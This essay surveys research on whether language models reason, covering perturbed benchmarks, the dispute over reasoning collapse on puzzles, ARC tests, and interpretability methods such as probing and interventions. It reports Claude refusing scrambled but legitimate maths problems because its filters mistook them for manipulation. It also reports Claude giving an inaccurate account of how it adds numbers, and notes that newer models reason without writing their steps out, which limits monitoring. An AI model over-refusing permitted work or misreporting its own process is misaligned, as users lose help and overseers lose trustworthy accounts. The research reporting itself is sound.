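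### New names, numbers and layouts

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways. This gave them 50 versions of a 100-question test, and each question needed the same steps in every version. They kept the numbers close to the original range so that the arithmetic would not get harder.

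Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was high compared with the scores on the variants, which suggests that some models had been trained on the originals. GPT-4o scored only negligibly lower on the variants.

Scores also varied between the 50 tests, with the best and worst differing by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues see this variation as a sign of fragile reasoning, and write that a student who understood the mathematics would not show it when only the names changed. But chance alone produces a lot of variation. If a model had an independent 85% chance of answering each question correctly, its score out of 100 would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.85 × 0.15) ≈ 3.6, and the best and worst of 50 tests would typically be about 16 points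 apart. A student who made careless slips at the same rate would show the same spread. The gap between scores on the original questions and scores on the variants is better evidence of fragile reasoning.

The most striking result was that every model did worse when a problem included an irrelevant remark. Performance fell by over 65% for Phi-3-mini and significantly even for o1-preview. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so using them all is a good statistical shortcut, but it fails when a problem includes an irrelevant number.

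The researchers also made problems longer, for instance by adding a second price change to a question about the cost of a phone call. Accuracy fell faster with each added condition. This drop is weaker evidence against reasoning because an extra condition changes the solution as well as the text.

Newer models handle changes of layout much better. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) alters the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some versions spell every word backwards, or mix in a second problem letter by letter. When the text needs decoding, the prompt explains how. Averaged over the 13 changes, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for the open model Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B.

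Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped by 52%, which put it level with Nemotron-7B, a far smaller model. Most of that drop came from refusals, so the score alone is a very misleading measure of Claude's mathematical ability. Golikov and colleagues suspect that Claude's safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model.

A model may also fail to decode a problem that it could otherwise solve. When the text of the 2024 problems ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of them and Qwen3 solved 16%. When the text ran up and down the columns, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen3 about 1%. The problems were identical, so the drop must come from reading the grid. Answers longer than 32,000 tokens also counted as wrong, which penalises a model that needs a lot of text to unscramble the question.

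To remove decoding from the test, the researchers put several ordinary problems in one prompt and graded only the last. The open models did worse on it when they had solved other problems first. This drop is a clear failure of invariance, since the solution to the last problem doesn't depend on the others. In the models whose internals the researchers examined, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier, irrelevant problems.

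### Changed rules

A model that adds correctly in base 10 may have learned addition in general, or only addition in base 10. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, designed 11 tasks to distinguish such cases. They write a task as f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the "world", the conditions that are normally left unstated. For addition, w includes the number base. A system with a general method should do about as well when w changes, provided the new version is no harder.

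In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and each place is worth nine times the one to its right. Adding 35 and 46 starts with 5 plus 6, which is eleven, or one nine with two left over. Writing the 2 and carrying the 1 gives 82. The same carrying procedure gives 81 in base 10.

A model might fail because it didn't understand the instruction, so Wu and colleagues included a comprehension check. For addition, they asked the model which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 40 follows 38. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums when it wrote out its steps.

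| Base | Comprehension check | Sums, no examples | Sums, after 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Without examples, GPT-4 did better on sums in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. This suggests that the difference came from familiarity rather than difficulty. The gap between bases 10 and 9 widened with longer sums. On four-digit sums, GPT-4 still got 83.4% right in base 10 but only 14.6% in base 9.

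The last column is more favourable to the model. Sixteen worked examples cover only a small fraction of the possible two-digit sums, so GPT-4 must have learned much of the method from them. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum. They also found that models that did well under the usual conditions tended to do well under the changed ones, so ordinary tests are still informative.

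Other tasks showed similar drops. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a chess opening was legal 87.8% of the time with the normal starting position and 53.6% of the time with knights and bishops swapped, where guessing gives 50%. On logic problems, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the researchers rewrote the premises to contradict common sense. As with QMFOLBench, the content of the problems affected accuracy, although only their form should have. GPT-4's figures are now out of date, but the comprehension check remains a good model for later tests.

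### Common and rare answers

The unusual tasks in the base experiment might still have been harder. *Embers of autoregression* compares tasks that differ little except in how often they occur in ordinary text. It argues that a model trained to predict internet text should do better when the task, the answer or the question is common, even if a fixed procedure gives the answer.

One test uses shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common online as a shift of 12, though neither is harder to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." For the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced the fluent but incorrect answer "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

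The likelihood of the answer also mattered. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the result was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. Part of the gap may be reasonable, because a decoder that makes occasional errors can catch them when the message should be normal English but not when it is meant to be gibberish. However, a decoder that followed the procedure reliably would not need this check.

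In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on a preview of o1. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The task's frequency seemed to matter much less. o1 scored 100% on forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% on the rarer task of using the second letters.

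Such high scores can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two tasks harder. In one, every word to be sorted began with the letter i, and o1 now did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. They also counted the tokens in its hidden chain of thought. For acronyms, o1 used far more tokens on the rare version than on the common one, though it got nearly all of both right. Training for reasoning had reduced the influence of frequency but had not removed it.

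### Larger puzzles

A tester can also keep the rules fixed and make the problem bigger. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, did this with four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

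In Checker Jumping, swapping the sides of n red and n blue pieces takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move, and the researchers collected 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size.

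They compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that did not write a long chain of thought. They described three regimes:

- On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better, and used fewer tokens.
- On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better.
- On large puzzles, both kinds collapsed to nearly zero.

The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until near the size at which accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, though most were well below their token limits. On easy puzzles they often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help with the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, even though the model then only had to follow it.

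Solution length did not predict failure across puzzles either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing examples are rare online. If so, part of the effect of puzzle size comes from how rarely larger puzzles appear in the training data.

### The dispute over the collapse

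The essay *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM presented the result as further evidence that reasoning models can't reason reliably beyond their training distribution. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment instead. Claude Opus wrote most of this comment.

One objection was that some answers were too long to write. At about 10 tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution for n disks takes roughly 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, but thirteen need about 82,000, more than the 64,000 the experiment allowed. Some models also stopped before reaching the limit, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

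Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the simulator had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. A long answer is also likely to contain an error even if the model gets almost every token right, just as small errors add up over ProLong's long proofs.

In a small rerun, Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves themselves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics and left a full experiment to others.

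In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion because the models' performance had already collapsed on smaller puzzles. Models began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight disks, far below the token limit, and with eight disks they made their first wrong move at around move 40. Most models failed River Crossing starting at three pairs, which is solvable.

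They also reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes the model always choose its most probable token, and the collapse remained. With eight disks, R1 did slightly better with random sampling (18.2%) than at temperature zero.

Accumulated error doesn't explain the Tower of Hanoi results well. Suppose "almost every time" means that Claude solved 99% of the 31-move puzzles. At the same error rate per move, it would still solve about 92% of the 255-move puzzles (0.99^(255/31)). The models failed at about that size, so their error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle. Lawsen's point about stopping early can't explain an illegal move at move 40 either.

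Asking a model for a program tests something different from asking it to list the moves. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could recall the solution without being able to work through it. But a person who wrote the program and declined to list 32,767 moves by hand would hardly seem unable to reason. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the Apple paper's title, namely that these models could often state a method that they could not reliably carry out in text.

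That may no longer be true of the strongest models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Bubeck said that models since GPT-5.5 do not have the problem and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. His claim is plausible for these puzzles, but problem size can still matter, since GPT-5.5 did much worse on ProLong's longer deductions.

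Researchers can also measure the effect of size without looking for a single breaking point. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses four simple tasks, one of which is adding n numbers between 0 and 100. It records how many problems a model solves at each size and how long its correct responses are, and fits the average length to a power law:

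length ≈ c × n^α

Here c and α are constants for a given model and task. A model that adds one number at a time should write about twice as much for twice as many numbers, so α should be about 1. An estimate far from 1 would be a reason to check whether the model is using a different method, even if its answers were right.

### Puzzles that need a new method

All these tests start from a task the model may already have a procedure for. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, distinguishes applying a stored procedure from building a new one for an unfamiliar task, and counts only the second as reasoning in the full sense. By that definition, the courier's rule program does not reason, because someone supplied its procedure.

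Chollet proposed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) gives examples of what the rules involve, such as extending a diagonal line from an object to the edge, recognising a rotated shape, or comparing quantities. Chollet kept 200 puzzles hidden so that developers could not train on them.

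Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI for years. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of one restricted set, and 87.5% with far more computing power. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles, each solved by at least two people. Reasoning models at first scored in single digits on it, but their scores have since risen steeply. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover.

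A high score shows that a model produces the right grids, but not which rule it used. Suppose a puzzle's intended rule is "keep the tallest object", and the tallest object in every example is red. The rule "keep the red object" would also give the right grids for those examples, but it would fail if the tallest object were blue.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), a study from the Santa Fe Institute, looked for such cases with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around basic concepts. The researchers asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both the output grid and the rule in words. They classified each rule by hand as the intended one, a different one that also fitted, or wrong, and did the same for rules written by people. The models often got the right grid by using what the study calls surface-level "shortcuts".

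This is a good reason to expect trouble with new variations, but it's less clear that it counts against reasoning in Chollet's sense. A few examples always fit more than one rule, and a model that finds an unexpected rule that fits them all has still built a procedure for an unfamiliar task. The model also states its rule as part of its answer, so the stated rule may not describe how the model produced the grid.

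### People also do worse

A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar versions of problems doesn't prove that a system isn't reasoning, because people have trouble with these too. Most adults would add slowly in base 9 and make mistakes. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* lists many weaknesses that models share with people, including sensitivity to the framing of a question and the order of the information.

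Wu and colleagues reply by distinguishing competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they manage under particular conditions. They hypothesize that people would do worse in base 9 under time pressure but recover when they have time to check their work. Giving GPT-4 more worked examples, a rough equivalent of more time, closed the gap in base 8 but left a gap of about 11 points in base 9.

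The size and pattern of a drop are therefore more informative than its existence, and judging them requires human results on the same problems. For the AIME, Shojaee and colleagues note that human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, while the models they examined scored lower. The 2025 problems were apparently no harder for people, although different people sat the two contests, so difficulty alone is a poor explanation for the models' drop. A more likely explanation is that the 2024 problems had leaked into the models' training data.

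ConceptARC lets researchers compare people and models on the same puzzles. Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, found a large gap between people and GPT-4. GPT-4V, which received the puzzles as images, did substantially worse than GPT-4, which received them as text. Later models have surpassed that result. But the Santa Fe study collected written rules from both people and models, so it could show a difference between them that accuracy alone would miss.

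For some purposes, the comparison with humans doesn't matter. An accountant who needs sums in base 9 needs a program that makes no more mistakes there than in base 10, even if people find base 9 harder. Matching people is a reasonable test of whether a model deserves the same description as a person, but a poor test of whether it applies a procedure reliably, which is what Tal Linzen asks for.

### Mitchell's principles for testing

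Melanie Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" and proposes testing it the way psychologists test babies and animals, who also can't explain how they got an answer. She set out six principles for assessing machine cognition in an interview with Quanta Magazine. Her advice includes being wary of human-centred assumptions, running control experiments, varying the test items, separating performance from competence, and studying failures as closely as successes.

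A control exposed the horse Clever Hans, who could no longer tap out the right number when the questioner didn't know it. The comprehension check in the number-base experiment serves a similar purpose by ruling out the possibility that GPT-4 had missed the instruction.

Studying the failures would have prevented two of the mistakes described above. Claude's refusals looked like poor mathematics until the researchers read the responses. Models also seemed to plan badly on some River Crossing puzzles, until Lawsen checked and found that those puzzles had no solutions.

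A test score can understate or overstate a model's reasoning. A model that stops listing moves may be more capable than its score indicates, while one that keeps the red object gets a perfect score on the puzzle using the wrong rule. Testers can often tell which has happened by making one more variant, which allows a shorter answer in the first case and includes a tall blue object in the second.

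## Judging reasoning by what happens inside the model

Varying a problem can expose a shortcut, but it gives only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer. Under a stricter standard, a system reasons if the steps of its internal computation correspond to the steps of the inference. The network whose parameters Zhang and colleagues set by hand to run forward chaining clearly meets this standard, but the one they trained relied partly on counting the rules.

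Nobody sets the numbers inside a large language model by hand, so researchers in the field of interpretability have to work out what they represent. Much of their work is on activations, the temporary numbers a model computes while processing a text. The weights, by contrast, stay fixed after training.

### Reading activations and changing them

Suppose a language model is given the courier's rule that every parcel over 10 kg is insured, followed by the weight of Ana's parcel. If the model applies the rule, something inside it should represent the intermediate step, that the parcel weighs more than 10 kg.

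Probing looks for a step like this. A researcher gives the model a thousand prompts with different parcel weights and records the activations h, a long list of numbers, for each. The researcher then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to compute

score = w · h + c

Training adjusts w and c until the score is positive for parcels over 10 kg and negative for the rest. If the probe also works on new prompts, the activations contain information about whether the parcel weighs over 10 kg.

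An intervention tests whether the model uses that information. While the model processes the prompt about Ana's 12 kg parcel, the researcher replaces the activity that represents "over 10 kg" with activity that represents "under 10 kg" and changes nothing else. If the answer depends on this step, it should change from "insured" to "does not follow", even though the prompt still gives the weight as 12 kg.

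Probing alone is weak evidence for two reasons. A flexible enough probe could find the number 12 in the activations and learn to compare it with 10, even if the model never does. The model may also contain the information without using it to produce the answer.

A successful intervention can mislead too. The courier's shortcut program prints "insured" when a number is large, so changing its internal value from "large" to "small" would also change its answer. To distinguish the shortcut program from the rule program, the researcher has to repeat the intervention after the firm reverses its rule. The same change now turns "does not follow" into "insured" in the rule program, but still stops the shortcut program from printing "insured".

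### Planning in school arithmetic

In a 2024 instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues used probing to study planning. They trained a version of GPT-2 with about 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial school arithmetic problems. Each problem describes, in randomly ordered sentences, how quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom depend on other quantities. The harder set has at least 90 trillion solution templates, far too many for the model to memorize.

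The model was trained on problems with up to 21 operations. It solved 99% of new problems like these and around 80% of the hardest ones, which needed up to 32 operations. It also rarely calculated anything it didn't need. For example, if X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, the shortest way to find Y leaves out E, and the model has to determine which quantities are needed to solve it that way.

The researchers trained probes for six properties, including whether a quantity is needed for the answer and whether the model can calculate it next. They probed for the first property just after the question, before the model had written any of its solution. On the harder set, with the question at the end, this probe was right 99.6% of the time for problems with 21 operations and 95.5% for those with 32. Probes trained the same way on a network with random weights did much worse, so most of the probes'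 accuracy came from information the trained model had already computed.

The model's mistakes provide better evidence that it used this information. When the researchers replaced a problem's question with a different one, the model included an average of about one unnecessary quantity for every two solutions. On the harder problems, the probe had wrongly classed about four in five of these extra quantities as necessary, compared with an error rate of about one in ten for all quantities. Some of the model's mistakes were therefore predictable before it started writing. This is still a correlation, because the researchers did not change the activations to see whether the solution changed too.

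Before the model had read the question, a probe could also recover from its activations which quantities depended on which others, even for quantities that turned out not to matter. Ye and colleagues describe this as a skill beyond what the training data required. It may be less surprising than their description suggests, since working out all the dependencies in advance could help a model that doesn't yet know the question. The result also illustrates why finding information with a probe doesn't establish that a particular answer depends on it.

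### Replacing Texas with California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used interventions to study a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly answered "Austin". It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the state's capital, or it may have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

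Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer. For the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

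This describes only the replacement model, so the researchers tested the result on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features made Claude name other state capitals, while suppressing a group of features that promote naming a capital made it give answers that were not capitals. The researchers also suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

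This is strong evidence that Claude used the intermediate step, because the new answer is the one that follows from the new state. However, the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two-step route. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, mainly when the replacement was not an American state. The step therefore works somewhat like a variable, but some values are harder to substitute than others. Gary Marcus's definition requires an operation that works on any value.

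Claude also planned ahead when writing rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", it activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the next line, then ended that line with "rabbit". Changing these features at the line break affected how the next line ended, but changing them later had no effect. This is stronger evidence of internal planning than probing alone could provide, though the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

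### Two routes to 95

Claude's method for adding 36 and 59 differed from the one taught in school. One group of features computed an approximate sum, near 92. Another group computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9. Claude combined the two results to get 95.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers found no sign of this procedure in the features they traced. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately.

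The method combines heuristics, but it can be exact. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so if the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the one nearest the estimate is the true sum. The estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. An estimate of 89 would have given 85 instead. Unlike the school method, this one is therefore reliable only when the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

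Claude also used parts of this method in other contexts. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal was founded ends in 9, so adding the volume number gives a year ending in 5. Claude predicted 1995 as the publication year. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Combining a stored addition fact with knowledge about a journal comes close to Bottou's definition of reasoning, even if the stored fact works like a row in a table.

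Lindsey and colleagues found a similar combination when they asked Claude which symptom to check next in a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. Claude internally represented preeclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of another condition it had considered. They describe part of the process as logical steps, but say Claude also seemed to use many heuristics in parallel, some more medically sound than others.

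### Operations on variables

A model that follows an abstract rule should be able to apply it to words it has never seen in that pattern. For example, someone who reads "cup, lamp, cup" and "dog, tree, dog" can continue "pen, sky" with "pen" by following the rule that the third word repeats the first.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such a rule inside Llama3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and identified three stages:

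1. In early layers, some heads convert words into abstract variables according to how the words relate to one another. In the example, "pen" becomes something like A and "sky" becomes B.
2. In the middle layers, other heads work out which variable comes next. The earlier examples follow the pattern A, B, A, so the next one is A.
3. In later layers, a third group retrieves the word that A stands for, which is "pen".

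The second stage works on the variables instead of the words, which is the kind of operation Marcus said a system needs. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a neural network might implement a symbolic system, and training seems to have produced a small example here.

A network may develop such a mechanism only partway through training. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained networks from scratch on a similar task. With small vocabularies and few rules, the networks first solved it using simple statistics of the examples, and developed symbolic mechanisms only with further training. The same architecture can support either kind of solution, and a network can get answers right before it has acquired the symbolic one. Researchers who stopped training early could conclude that such networks use only statistics.

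### Subjects, objects and who chased whom

A network that represents symbols must also represent how they are arranged. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so if a network represented a sentence by adding up a list of numbers for each word, it couldn't tell them apart. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that networks solve this problem by combining each item, called a filler, with its position, called a role. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" that of object.

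A pair of letters gives a simple example. Let A be 1 and C be 3, and represent the first position by [1, 0] and the second by [0, 1]. Multiplying each letter by its position and adding the results gives

CA = 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1]

AC = 1 × [1, 0] + 3 × [0, 1] = [1, 3]

Adding the letters alone would give 4 for both. In the general version, fillers and roles are both long lists of numbers, and the representation is

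W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here f₁ is the first filler and r₁ is its role. ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. W stretches and rotates the result, and b shifts it. The structure can therefore be present even if the individual numbers look meaningless.

To test the proposal, the researchers fitted this formula to a network's activations, replaced the activations with the formula's output, and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. They first found such structure in seven language models by studying the activations at the end of a sentence or list. In that experiment, a separate network read the activations, so they couldn't tell whether the language models themselves used the structure.

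They therefore ran a stricter test on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs and three kinds of sentence rewriting. They replaced its representations of each problem in every layer and let the model itself produce the answer. With the best choice of roles, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on all six tasks.

The formula also predicts that subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another will edit one part of a representation. The table shows how often GPT-OSS answered after such an edit as if the input had changed in the same way.

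| Edit to the activations | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number, such as 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, so that the answer changes from −14 to −34 | 97.8% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject, so that "polite tourists" become "tourists" and "economists" become "polite economists" | 98.0% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a computer program | 95.0% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the clever gardener" from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

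The average across all 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. The edits are good evidence that the model's answers depend on something close to symbolic structure. The researchers also left some combinations out when fitting the formula, such as a particular word as the subject of a sentence. The formula still predicted how the model represented these combinations on every task except arithmetic, which suggests that the model builds them from separate parts.

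The study provides less evidence about inference, because it describes how the model represents a problem but not how it creates that representation or gets from it to an answer. Two syllogisms with the same premises and different conclusions could have equally orderly representations, and the model could still pick the wrong one. GPT-OSS got 24% of the syllogisms wrong. The researchers also chose the possible roles themselves, so the formula may contain distinctions that the model doesn't make.

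McCoy and colleagues conclude that neural networks come close to being symbolic systems but don't quite become them. In Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), Tom McCoy, the Yale linguist who led the work, compares this to a pointillist painting, which is only dots up close but shows patterns from further away. McCoy's earlier work found that o1 was less accurate when the right answer was an improbable piece of text. The two findings are compatible, since a model can represent the parts of a problem in an orderly way while familiarity still influences what it does with them.

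Many studies have found that networks have trouble with familiar words in new positions, which is puzzling if they represent words and positions separately. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data. If so, structure inside the model would not guarantee that it can handle new combinations.

### Which training documents matter

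Another source of evidence is the text a model learned from. Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how much individual training documents influenced a model's answers. A document's influence is roughly how much an answer would change if the document had counted for more or less in training.

For factual questions, the influential documents often contained the fact itself. For mathematical questions, they tended to show a procedure for solving that type of problem, such as a formula or a piece of code, and usually didn't contain the answer. The same documents often influenced the answers to several questions of one type, even when the numbers differed.

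As an invented example, a model may depend heavily on pages that mention Lima when it names the capital of Peru, but on pages that explain slopes using other numbers when it calculates the slope of a line. This counts against the idea that models answer mathematical questions by recalling the answers. It is compatible with a looser version of Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval", in which the model recalls a method and fills in new numbers. But the courier's rule program also applies a stored method to new numbers.

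The estimates don't show what the model computes when it answers. A document about slopes could have taught it a general method, a rough approximation or just the usual wording of a solution. We also learn little about any single document from its influence, since a model may learn the same method from thousands of similar ones.

### Rules, heuristics or a mixture

Together, the experiments suggest that models combine intermediate steps and general rules with memorization and shortcuts. Swapping Texas for California reveals a real intermediate step, and Llama3-70B seems to apply some rules to variables, but Claude adds numbers using an estimate and a memorized table of digits. The mixture varies between tasks and during training, and it can occur within a single answer, as when Claude used both the two-step route and the shortcut to get from Dallas to Austin.

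Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that models have a small set of internal representations available for flexible reasoning, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), each of these representations is linked to a word, but the model can use the concept without writing that word. Blocking the representations left Claude able to converse fluently but took away higher-order abilities. If this holds generally, fluent text is poor evidence that the reasoning part of a model is working.

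Whether heuristics count against reasoning depends on how closely the internal steps have to match the inference. When Claude added 36 and 59, it computed quantities that together determine the sum, but it did not carry digits as children learn to do at school. It seems fairer to require only that the quantities determine the answer than to require the school method, because people also use different methods for the same sum. This requirement still excludes a shortcut such as counting the rules in a logic problem, since the number of rules doesn't determine what follows from them.

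A process standard also has to allow for mistakes. If editing a step has the expected effect 90% of the time, the model usually depends on that step, but a symbolic program would respond correctly every time. Tal Linzen, who also worked on the GPT-OSS study, considers reliability essential, so for him evidence of symbolic structure alone wouldn't settle whether a model reasons.

### How much of a model researchers can explain

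The most controlled experiments use small models and artificial problems. Ye and colleagues say their findings may not apply directly to models like GPT-4. Larger models take a lot of computing to study. The experiments on GPT-OSS, a modest model by current standards, took more than 3,000 hours on high-end chips, so the researchers could examine only one model in that depth.

Work on commercial models relies on selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Even those explanations cover only a small part of what the model does. The replacement model leaves some of the original's activity unexplained, and it copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. So the Dallas example shows that two-step inference can happen inside a language model, but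 not how often.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into components, but it now gives priority to work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

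Translating activations into ordinary language has been easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, though the descriptions did become more informative. Like a probe's output, such a description suggests what information is present, but researchers need an intervention or some other check to establish whether the model uses it. Anthropic's team uses tools of this kind to monitor models but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

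Some researchers are more optimistic about a full explanation. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most individual neurons are understandable even in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not explain how billions of them combine to produce an answer.

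Internal evidence is becoming more necessary because newer models write down less of what they do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning in its chain of thought. The experiments described here mostly trace a single short answer, but a model working on an open mathematics problem may generate many thousands of tokens, each produced by a separate pass through the network.
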